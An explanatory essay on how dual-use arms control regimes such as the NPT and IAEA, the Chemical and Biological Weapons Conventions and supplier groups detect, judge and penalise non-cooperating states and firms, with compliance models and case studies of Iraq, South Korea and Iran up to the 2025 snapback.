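# How dual-use arms control regimes handle states and firms that refuse to cooperate

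## What are these regimes, and what counts as refusing to cooperate?

Dual-use technologies, materials and knowledge have both civilian and weapons uses. Since the 1950s governments have set up treaties, inspectorates and export-control groups to control the nuclear, chemical and biological ones. A regime is a treaty or informal arrangement together with its rules, organisation and routine practice. Each of these regimes tries to prevent weapons use without interfering with civilian use, but none can compel a state to take part. Some states have stayed out. Others have joined and then cheated, shut out inspectors, left, or used their vote to block decisions. Firms have also sold controlled goods against the rules.

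Uranium enrichment is the best-known dual-use technology. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, nowadays by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to a few per cent, and a bomb needs roughly 90. The same type of centrifuge can produce both, so when a country stops somewhere in between, its neighbours can't be sure what it intends. Inspectors can measure the enrichment level precisely, but they have to infer what the uranium is for. Iran has enriched to 60 per cent, which Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke* describes as well above the needs of civilian power and below weapons grade. By May 2024, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, it had enough of this material for three weapons if it enriched the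 stock further.

Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint ink and to dissolve dyes for textile printing, according to the chemical-hazard database Haz-Map, but it is also a precursor of sulfur mustard (mustard gas). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sorts chemicals into three lists, called Schedules, based on how dangerous they are and how useful they are for ordinary purposes. OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) puts sulfur mustard in Schedule 1 and thiodiglycol in Schedule 2, among chemicals with real but small-scale civilian uses. Countries must declare their production of Schedule 2 chemicals and may not export them to states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. A company that makes thiodiglycol for ink can therefore face international inspections even if it has done nothing wrong.

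### The treaties and the supplier groups

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is an exchange between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Under the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and gain a claim to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. States with nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, and excludes any state that develops nuclear weapons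 later. Nearly all states belong to the treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

The treaty has no inspectors of its own and relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna body founded in 1957 that also promotes civilian nuclear power. The agency's accounting and inspections are called safeguards. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes two levels of them. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency checks that a state's declarations of its nuclear material are correct and complete. If the state also accepts an Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access, the agency can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. A Board of Governors of 35 states makes the political decisions. Thirteen of them hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects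 the other 22, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares security agreements to inform future ones on AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, holds every member to the same rule: give up chemical weapons and destroy any it has. The OPCW, which implements the convention, has 193 member states. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither, according to OPCW (2025). A Conference of all the members oversees an Executive Council of 41 states and a Technical Secretariat, whose inspectors routinely visit ordinary chemical plants. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, though none had done so by 2019. Members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members, a rule that Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement*,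 consider a strong economic reason to comply.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2024). It has no inspectorate. Revill and colleagues note that its support unit had three staff in 2019 and neither the mandate nor the capacity to detect a breach or even raise one. Members are supposed to send each other reports on subjects such as biodefence, but many do not. Between 2023 and 2026 their annual meeting lasted three days, according to UNIDIR (2026). A member that suspects a breach can request consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Cuba requested consultations in 1997, when it accused the United States of a biological attack, but the outcome was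 ambiguous. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the treaty's meetings, accepts that the convention lacks institutions and formal verification, but gives it much of the credit for preventing biological weapons from becoming widespread. The convention's share of the credit is hard to determine, since armies may have had other reasons not to adopt these weapons.

Four informal groups of exporting states operate alongside the treaties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with nuclear materials and equipment, the Australia Group with chemical and biological ones, and the Missile Technology Control Regime with rockets and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods, including electronics. Members agree on what to control, and each then grants or refuses export licences under its own law. Security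 Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have export controls, whether or not it belongs to a group. Revill and colleagues report that some outsiders regard the groups as arbitrary suppliers' cartels. The complaint has some force because the NPT promises its members the fullest possible exchange of nuclear technology, yet most of them have no part in a supplier group's decisions about what they may buy.

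The regimes differ most in what happens after someone suspects a breach.

| | NPT and IAEA | CWC and OPCW | BWC | Supplier groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 190 states | 193 states | Just under 190 or 190, depending on the count | A few dozen states each |
| Who inspects | IAEA inspectors | OPCW inspectors | No one | No common inspectorate; members may check on their own exports |
| Who decides that a breach has occurred | IAEA Board of Governors | Executive Council and Conference | No standing body; members judge for themselves or go to the Security Council | Each member for itself |
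| Who can punish | The Board, by cutting aid; the General Conference, by suspending rights; the Security Council | The Conference, by suspending rights or recommending joint measures; the Security Council | The Security Council | Each member, by refusing licences |
| How a member leaves | Three months' notice, with reasons | 90 days' notice, with reasons | Three months' notice, with reasons | It stops taking part |

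CBW Events (2025) gives 189 parties to the BWC after Comoros and Kiribati joined, while SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190, also including those two states.

### Six kinds of non-cooperation

Refusing to cooperate covers more than breaking rules. Egypt, for example, has never signed the CWC, so it has no obligations under it. Diplomats call such a state a holdout, and the treaty's procedures for dealing with violators do not apply to it. Other governments can penalize a holdout for staying out or offer it incentives to join, but they cannot accuse it of violating the treaty.

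Withdrawal is also lawful, at least in form. Article X of the NPT and the equivalent CWC article (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Duration and Withdrawal*) both let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must send its reasons to the Security Council, but neither article gives anyone the power to reject them. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts that the IAEA Board reported it to the Security Council the following month for breaching its safeguards agreement, so the announcement did not excuse its earlier breaches. A state can also leave the IAEA and remain in the NPT, since the two memberships are separate.

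A member can block decisions without breaking the rules or leaving the regime. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so one objection is enough, and Russia faces accusations of blocking updates to the control lists. Wasil and colleagues classify this as non-compliance. That seems too strong, because a consensus rule gives every member a veto, and using it for bad reasons doesn't break the rule. Blocking updates still does real damage, because a control list that never changes soon stops matching the technology.

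Most people think of cheating as a secret breach of the rules. The Soviet Union belonged to the BWC and developed biological weapons anyway until defectors exposed the programme. A secret violator wants the benefits of membership, including everyone else's restraint, without accepting the same limits.

A state that obstructs openly stays in the treaty, denies having a weapons programme, and refuses to let inspectors in. In November 2026 Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the IAEA cannot demand access to sites under threat or attack while refusing to condemn the strikes on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). A government may refuse access to hide something, to protest, or to gain bargaining leverage, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

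The treaties do not bind firms directly. In the 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines using false export papers. Such an offence falls under national law, so the outcome depends on whether the firm's own government wants to enforce that law. The CWC addresses this by requiring members to write its rules into their national law.

Many failures fit none of these categories. In the CWC's early years, many members underestimated the paperwork and new laws that the convention required, and unintentionally fell short. Revill and colleagues, drawing on the work of the chemical-weapons specialist Ralf Trapp, note that other members did not call this non-compliance. Technical help is a sensible response to such failures, but not to a hidden weapons plant.

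### From detection to penalty

When a regime responds to a suspected breach, the usual order is detection, a formal finding, referral to the Security Council, and a penalty. The process can stall at any point.

Detection depends on inspectors, spies, exiles and states' own admissions. In 1992, IAEA staff noticed discrepancies in North Korea's first declaration. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. Romania, South Korea and Libya in effect reported themselves. Satellites help less with chemical and biological weapons, because the plants that make them look much like plants that make other things. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection when a state's information is inadequate, but by 2019 it had used this power only twice, in Romania at Romania's own request and in North Korea, which refused. Revill and colleagues worry that disuse is making such inspections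 so politically charged that no one will dare to call for them.

A finding of non-compliance is a political decision about technical evidence. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board for a decision. Carlson (2022) complains in *IAEA safeguards* that the Board has no agreed definition of non-compliance. He reads it as a material breach, meaning one that affects the purpose of the agreement. The clearest form is diversion, the use of nuclear material for a prohibited purpose, but refusing to cooperate with safeguards can also qualify. Even if no bomb has been found, the standard agreement lets the Board report a state when the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

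That wording matters because states that shut inspectors out could otherwise avoid a finding by leaving no evidence. Carlson would still hold the Board to the balance of probabilities, under which it should not treat ignorance as proof and must look seriously into any reasonable explanation. Attempts to count the Board's findings show how loosely it has worked in practice. Carlson lists six between 1991 and 2011: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Revill and colleagues, following the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen, instead group Romania and Libya with Egypt and South Korea as states whose breaches never received the label.

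Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but there is no deadline, and the Board has sometimes held a separate vote on referral. It declared Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it in February 2006. After a new finding in June 2025, diplomats again expected to need a second resolution, MyJoyOnline reported. The Board passed one on 9 September 2026, the first referral of Iran in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to three, with Russia and China opposed and eight abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026). Such a gap gives a state time to correct the problem, but also gives others time to lose interest or act without the Board. Under the CWC, the Conference must take cases "of particular gravity" to the United Nations, but it decides which cases those are.

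The penalties that the organisations can impose themselves are light, and a country that no longer wants their assistance loses little from them. The IAEA can cut off technical assistance, ask for its materials back and, by a two-thirds vote of its General Conference, suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out similar powers for the OPCW's Conference over a member that ignores a request to correct its conduct. In cases of serious damage to the convention, the Conference can "recommend" collective measures, which each government is free to decline.

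Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The process therefore tends to end there when the accused is one of the five or is protected by one of them. Governments that still want a penalty then act on their own, with measures such as trade sanctions, criminal prosecutions or military strikes. They sometimes act before the regime has finished its work. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States relied on its own assessment of the Iraqi nuclear programme rather than the IAEA's.

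## Why would a state comply when no one can force it to?

Outright violations of the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties are rare, according to Revill and colleagues, even though any one of five governments can veto the only sanctions that bind every state. Scholars disagree about why violations are rare, and their explanations imply different remedies.

### Help or penalties

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They doubt that anyone could prove this. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is not obvious whether that record counts for or against the assumption. They adopt it because it is useful and because they find it plausible. Following an existing rule takes a busy government less effort than deciding each time whether to break it. States also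 negotiate treaties for years and need not sign them, so the treaties usually contain terms the parties can accept. And officials, like most people, feel that they ought to obey the law.

On this view, most breaches are not deliberate. Some come from vague treaty wording, and others from a government's inability to do what it promised. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. Rich countries fall short too. Iraq's nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, despite both countries' export controls. Some breaches are only delays, because passing new laws and changing industries takes years.

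Chayes and Chayes would respond to breaches with consultation, technical help and more openness about what each state is doing. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also think a treaty can survive some breaches, much as a speed limit still works when most drivers go slightly over it. This view, known as the managerial theory, fits the early years of the chemical convention, when many members simply underestimated the paperwork.

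It suits secret weapons programmes much less well. Chayes and Chayes considered nearly all the alleged Soviet violations of arms control treaties open to argument. That was too generous, since the Soviet Union was also running the biological weapons programme that defectors exposed. Their own nuclear examples include penalties and pressure, such as the American pressure that ended plans for reprocessing plants in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. (Reprocessing extracts plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, from used reactor fuel.)

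Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high and enforcement rare, but doubt that this shows enforcement to be unnecessary. Governments that can't enforce a treaty may choose terms that are easier to keep. The paper compares this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts. Orchestras in the district that cut rehearsals by 75 per cent make no more mistakes than the others, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without checking whether the orchestras that rehearsed less had picked easier music. This is a selection effect, because the treaties we can observe are the ones governments chose to sign, and these are systematically easier than the ones they avoided.

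Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Some famous arms control agreements were shallow. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of land-based long-range missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Good compliance with such terms is weak evidence that states would accept real sacrifices without the threat of punishment.

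A model of tariffs shows why more demanding agreements need heavier penalties. Two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them. As the agreed cut grows, both countries benefit more, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. In the worked example, a 5 per cent cut holds only if a country that cheats expects two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

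The real cases in the article are harder to interpret. For more than two decades, tanker crews routinely broke international limits on dumping oil at sea. New rules agreed in 1978 instead required tankers to have separate ballast tanks and let ports detain any ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school counts this as a success for transparency, because an inspector can see a tank more easily than a discharge at sea. Downs and colleagues credit the threat of detention. The rules introduced both changes together, so the case can't show how much each contributed. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington after the First World War supports the enforcement theory more clearly. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 per cent larger than announced, which is hard to blame on vague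 wording or a shortage of skilled staff.

The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race are hard to reconcile with the enforcement theory. The superpowers eliminated a whole class of missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and later agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, with no provisions for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts were shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. That is plausible for the later cuts but less so for a treaty signed in 1987. The reply also makes the theory difficult to refute, since anyone can reclassify a deep treaty as shallow once states have complied with it.

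Still, the idea of depth is useful for the NPT, because the same promise requires much more of some members than of others. A state that never wanted a bomb gives up almost nothing, while one with a capable nuclear industry and a hostile neighbour may give up a great deal. The first state's compliance is therefore poor evidence of what would restrain the second.

### After detection

The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection would deter a violator only if it feared consequences that outweighed its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 essay, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) summarises in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Governments were then preoccupied with detecting violations of a proposed nuclear test ban,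 and Iklé wanted them to study how a violator might escape the penalty once caught. He expected world opinion to forget quickly, and he thought an injured government might let a breach pass to protect another policy it valued more.

A simple inequality captures the argument. A state complies when

G < p × q × L

where G is its gain from cheating, p is the chance that others detect the cheating, q is the chance that they punish it once they have detected it, and L is the loss that the punishment inflicts. Suppose that G is 10, L is 40 and p is 0.5. If q is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 40 = 12, which is more than the gain, so the state complies. Now suppose that the state has a patron, a powerful friend that will shield it from penalties, and q drops to 0.1. The expected loss falls to 2 and the state cheats. Better inspections can't fix this. Even if inspectors were certain to catch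 the state, its expected loss would be only 4.

The kind of response also matters. Iklé separated measures that restore the previous military balance from measures that punish. Restorative measures only cancel the cheat's gain, so L is no larger than G, and the inequality cannot hold even if detection and response are both certain. The cheat can win or break even but cannot lose, a position Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A punitive response would leave the cheat worse off, for example by provoking a military build-up against it. But punishment also burdens the injured states with larger defence budgets and a more dangerous arms race, and they must convince the cheat beforehand that they are willing to accept those burdens.

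Even a violator without a patron can escape punishment. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's breaches, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's, because neither group felt directly threatened. Poor evidence makes punishment even less likely. In the 1980s the United States failed to persuade many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its clients were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, which damaged its credibility in later disputes. Roberts adds that some governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

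Inspectors can also accuse the wrong state. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, include this risk in a model that they built at Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They compare the expected value of cheating with the expected value of complying, and a state that may suffer punishment either way has less reason to comply. If punishment costs the innocent and the guilty the same, their condition becomes

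G < (x − f) × L

where x is the chance that a cheat suffers punishment (p × q in the simpler version) and f is the chance that a complying state does. In the example without a patron, x is 0.3. If f is just 0.05, the right-hand side falls from 12 to 10 and the incentive to comply disappears. Acting on weaker evidence catches more cheats but also raises f, so a lower standard of proof can weaken deterrence. Carlson's demand that the IAEA take innocent explanations seriously therefore has a practical justification as well as a legal one.

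### Reputation and repeated dealings

Governments can also respond to a breach by trusting the violator less, and no one can veto that. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman, in *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law* (2002), explains compliance largely by reputation. A state that breaks its word has more trouble finding partners and must offer more for the same deal. In the example with a patron, the gain is 10 and the expected penalty is 2. With an even chance of detection, the reputational loss from being caught would have to exceed 16 to outweigh the remaining gain of 8. Guzman expects reputation to have the most effect where the stakes are modest and less effect on arms agreements, where a state may have much more to gain by cheating.

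Chayes and Chayes reasonably object to explaining compliance by self-interest. If a good reputation counts as an interest, almost any act of compliance looks self-interested, and calculating a state's interests cannot show whether it would have kept a promise that did not benefit it.

When states deal with each other repeatedly, a state that has been cheated can also punish the cheater by no longer cooperating. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two states decide each round whether to keep an agreement. If both keep it, each receives R = 3. If only one cheats, it receives T = 5 and the other receives less than 1. If both cheat, each receives P = 1. In a single round, a state does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

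Now suppose that the game has no fixed end, and that each state cooperates until it detects cheating and then never cooperates again. Let δ be the weight that a state puts on the next round compared with the present one, between 0 and 1, and let k be the number of rounds in which a cheat profits before the other side detects it. During those k rounds the cheat earns 5 instead of 3. In every later round it earns 1 instead of 3. Adding up the gains and losses, with later rounds counting for less, gives the condition for cooperation:

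δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If detection takes one round, δ must be at least 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.71 for two rounds, 0.79 for three and 0.84 for four. A government with a δ of 0.8 would keep the agreement if it expected detection within three rounds, and break it if it expected detection to take four.

Slow decisions have the same effect as slow detection, because the violator keeps profiting until the other side acts. After its 2005 finding against Iran, the IAEA Board took more than four months to make a referral, which itself imposed no penalty.

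The threat of permanent retaliation is also hard to believe. A state that retaliates by ending cooperation also earns 1 instead of 3, so it has a reason to forgive, and a state that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. Enforcers can also tire, as Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) found in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. By 1927, Britain and France had lost the will to enforce the Versailles Treaty's limits on German arms.

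### What the models leave out

These calculations all treat a state as a single decision-maker. Germany in the 1920s was a democracy, but its army was determined to evade the Versailles limits, and its civilian leaders either sympathised or were too weak to stop it. A foreign threat against Germany did not fall equally on the people choosing to cheat. Domestic politics can also weaken the penalties governments agree on. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders keep penalties for breaking trade rules low because they expect to need to break the rules themselves when a domestic industry demands protection.

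Governments also misjudge how other states will respond to a breach. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. According to Koch and colleagues, Moscow knew that the Americans would probably detect it but expected a response it could accept. Instead, the United States demanded its removal for more than six years and tied the dispute to future arms agreements. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The case can support both theories, since the Americans stayed in the treaty and kept talking but also penalised the Soviets for delay. The change of government under Mikhail Gorbachev may have mattered as much as either the talks or the penalties.

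Prestige and principle are hard to include in G or L. Koch and colleagues think Germany wanted to restore its national greatness, which is worth more to a government than the military value of a few extra weapons. Revill and colleagues note that some states reject a type of weapon as illegitimate, or comply out of habit. Such states may never make the calculation.

A threat of force raises L, but it can also raise G, because a government that expects an attack has more use for a weapon that might deter one. Koch and colleagues report that Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il both believed their regimes were at stake, and that they compromised only under military threat, and then only temporarily. They conclude that such threats may be the most effective inducement for governments like these. But in all four cases they chose, states had already broken the rules, so the study cannot show how often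 milder pressure had been enough.

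## What happens when the IAEA finds a member in breach?

Iraq, South Korea and Iran all joined the NPT, accepted IAEA safeguards and then hid nuclear work from inspectors. The agency's Board of Governors found Iraq in breach within months of the first discoveries, took three years to find Iran in breach, and made no finding against South Korea. The seriousness of each breach explains part of the difference. The Board also considered how much each government was cooperating and whether a finding would spoil negotiations.

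### From the inspectors' report to the Security Council

A case usually begins with a discrepancy. Inspectors compare a state's declarations with its records and with their own measurements. They also wipe surfaces to collect uranium particles, which can reveal undeclared processing. If the state can't explain what they find, the Director General reports it to the Board, which tends to ask for cooperation several times before it uses the word non-compliance. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board passed five resolutions asking Iran to cooperate. Most Board decisions need only a majority of the members voting for or against, so no state has a veto and abstentions don't count.

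In its resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA's Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, and that the matter raised questions for the Security Council because the agency could not call the programme exclusively peaceful. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It put off the report to the Council, saying it would address the "timing and content" later.

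To act on a referral, the Council needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto. It can order the state to stop an activity and, if the state refuses, impose sanctions. It can also choose not to act, and it took no action after the Board reported Syria in 2011. The Board reported Libya in 2004 for information only, because the Libyan government had already agreed to give up its weapons programme.

### Iraq after the 1991 war

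Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and accounted for the material Iraq had declared. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors did not routinely enter because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there.

Inspectors got full access only after Iraq lost a war. After a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 made a permanent ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA and a new UN commission could inspect any site, remove material and destroy equipment.

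Iraq still tried to hide the programme. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who were chasing trucks loaded with calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with powerful magnets. In July the government admitted to enrichment work, and the Board found it in non-compliance, the agency's first such finding. In September Iraqi officials held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after the team seized documents on bomb design.

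The disarmament worked. By early 1994 the agency had removed the last of Iraq's known weapons-usable nuclear material, and American-led search teams found no sign after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had restarted the programme. But the Board's finding contributed little to this result, because the Council had imposed its terms three months before the finding and kept a trade embargo in place to enforce them. Iraq therefore shows what inspectors can do when a state has been defeated and the Council is united, but it is poor evidence of how well the ordinary procedure works.

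The discovery changed the ordinary rules because it showed that inspectors could confirm everything a state had declared and still miss a weapons programme. In 1992 the Board tightened the rule on new plants. States had normally described a new plant to the agency at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The new rule, known as modified Code 3.1, requires them to do so as soon as they decide to build.

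The Additional Protocol followed in 1997. A state that accepts it also reports on its uranium mines, manufacture of centrifuge parts and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at short notice and take samples. The protocol is voluntary, so a government planning a secret programme can decline it.

### South Korea's experiments

South Korea brought its Additional Protocol into force in February 2004. That August, while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, it admitted that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated plutonium in the early 1980s without reporting either experiment to the IAEA. The experiments produced only about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium and less than a gram of plutonium, but some of the uranium had reached 77 per cent enrichment, more than any power reactor needs.

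The South Korean government said that the scientists had acted without its knowledge, and it opened the laboratories to inspectors. In November the Board expressed serious concern through a statement by its chair, who also noted the small quantities, the country's cooperation and the lack of any sign that the experiments had continued. The Board passed no resolution and made no referral.

There is a reasonable case for this leniency. If non-compliance means a material breach, as Carlson argues, a few laboratory experiments may not qualify. Punishing a government for what it revealed in its first declaration under the protocol would also have discouraged others from signing. But South Korea was an American ally, and the Board had no written standard that distinguished South Korea's case from Iran's. A government on bad terms with Washington could fairly doubt that it would be treated the same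 way if it confessed.

### Iran from exposure to the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. (Reactors that use heavy water are well suited to making plutonium.) By late 2003 inspectors had established that Iran had concealed its centrifuge work for 18 years.

The Board could have made a finding then, but it held back because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and began to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally in December 2003. The arrangement collapsed in August 2005, when Iran resumed processing uranium for enrichment, and the Board made its finding the next month. When the Board referred the case to the Council in February 2006, Iran responded by ceasing to apply the protocol, which reduced inspectors' access.

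The UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching in July 2006. Iran refused, and in December the Council banned nuclear and missile-related trade with it and froze the assets of people and companies in the programme. It extended the sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Russia and China voted for all of these resolutions. Iran still went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. The United States and the European Union added much heavier sanctions on Iranian oil and banking. Serious negotiations began in 2013, after Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani president.

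In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for relief from most nuclear sanctions, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and apply the Additional Protocol again. IAEA (2025) put the cost of checking the deal and applying the protocol at €10.4 million a year, which is low compared with military spending.

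### How snapback worked

The Western governments worried that Iran might break the deal after sanctions were lifted, and that Russia or China would then veto reimposing them. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, addressed this by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than on whether to reimpose them.

Any state in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could notify the UN Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or the old sanctions returned. A veto normally protects the accused state, but here the United States, Britain or France could bring sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop them. The mechanism was due to expire in October 2025.

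It protected the Western states against Iranian cheating, but Iran had no comparable protection if a Western state left the deal, as the United States did in May 2018. President Donald Trump objected that the limits would expire too soon and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States restored its own sanctions, including secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for doing business with Iran. The European governments stayed in the deal, but most large European companies pulled out of Iran rather than risk losing the American market.

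Iran could answer only by breaking its own commitments. It stayed within the limits for about a year and then exceeded them in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and two months later it began enriching to 60 per cent. At the UN, Iran's ambassador blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal and on the three European countries' failure to keep their own commitments, according to Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown*. The withdrawal largely explains the higher enrichment, which broke limits that Iran had respected while it received the deal's benefits. But it can't excuse Iran's silence about undeclared nuclear sites, because the duty to declare them comes from its 1974 safeguards agreement, which the United States had no power to cancel.

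Leaving the deal also weakened the United States' claim to use snapback. In August 2020 it tried to trigger the mechanism itself, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members rejected the attempt because the United States had left the deal two years before. It then had to rely on Britain, France and Germany, which still had the right to trigger snapback.

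### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

The new finding arose from a dispute over older activities. From 2019, inspectors pressed Iran about traces of processed uranium at places it had never declared. The agency eventually concluded that three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018 and then moved it, and the agency does not know where. The Board accused Iran of cleaning up sites and giving inaccurate explanations. Iran maintained that it had declared everything.

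On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 in favour. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its underground plant at Fordow. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities on 22 June.

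The IAEA Board found Iran in breach in 2025, based entirely on Iran's conduct before the strikes, so wartime conditions can't explain that conduct. The resolution that the Board passed in June 2026, by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions, only recalled the 2025 finding. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the finding to June 2026 and presents it as a result of Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes.

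Iran interprets the timing differently. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Nobody plans an air campaign of that size in a day, so the finding can hardly have caused the attack. But it may have made the attack easier to justify, and a government deciding whether to admit inspectors has reason to consider that.

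### The return of UN sanctions

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation until the country's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met (IAEA, 2025).

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before the mechanism expired. According to the United Nations record, they had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for renewed inspections, but the Europeans considered this too little. Only four Security Council members voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at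 the end of the month.

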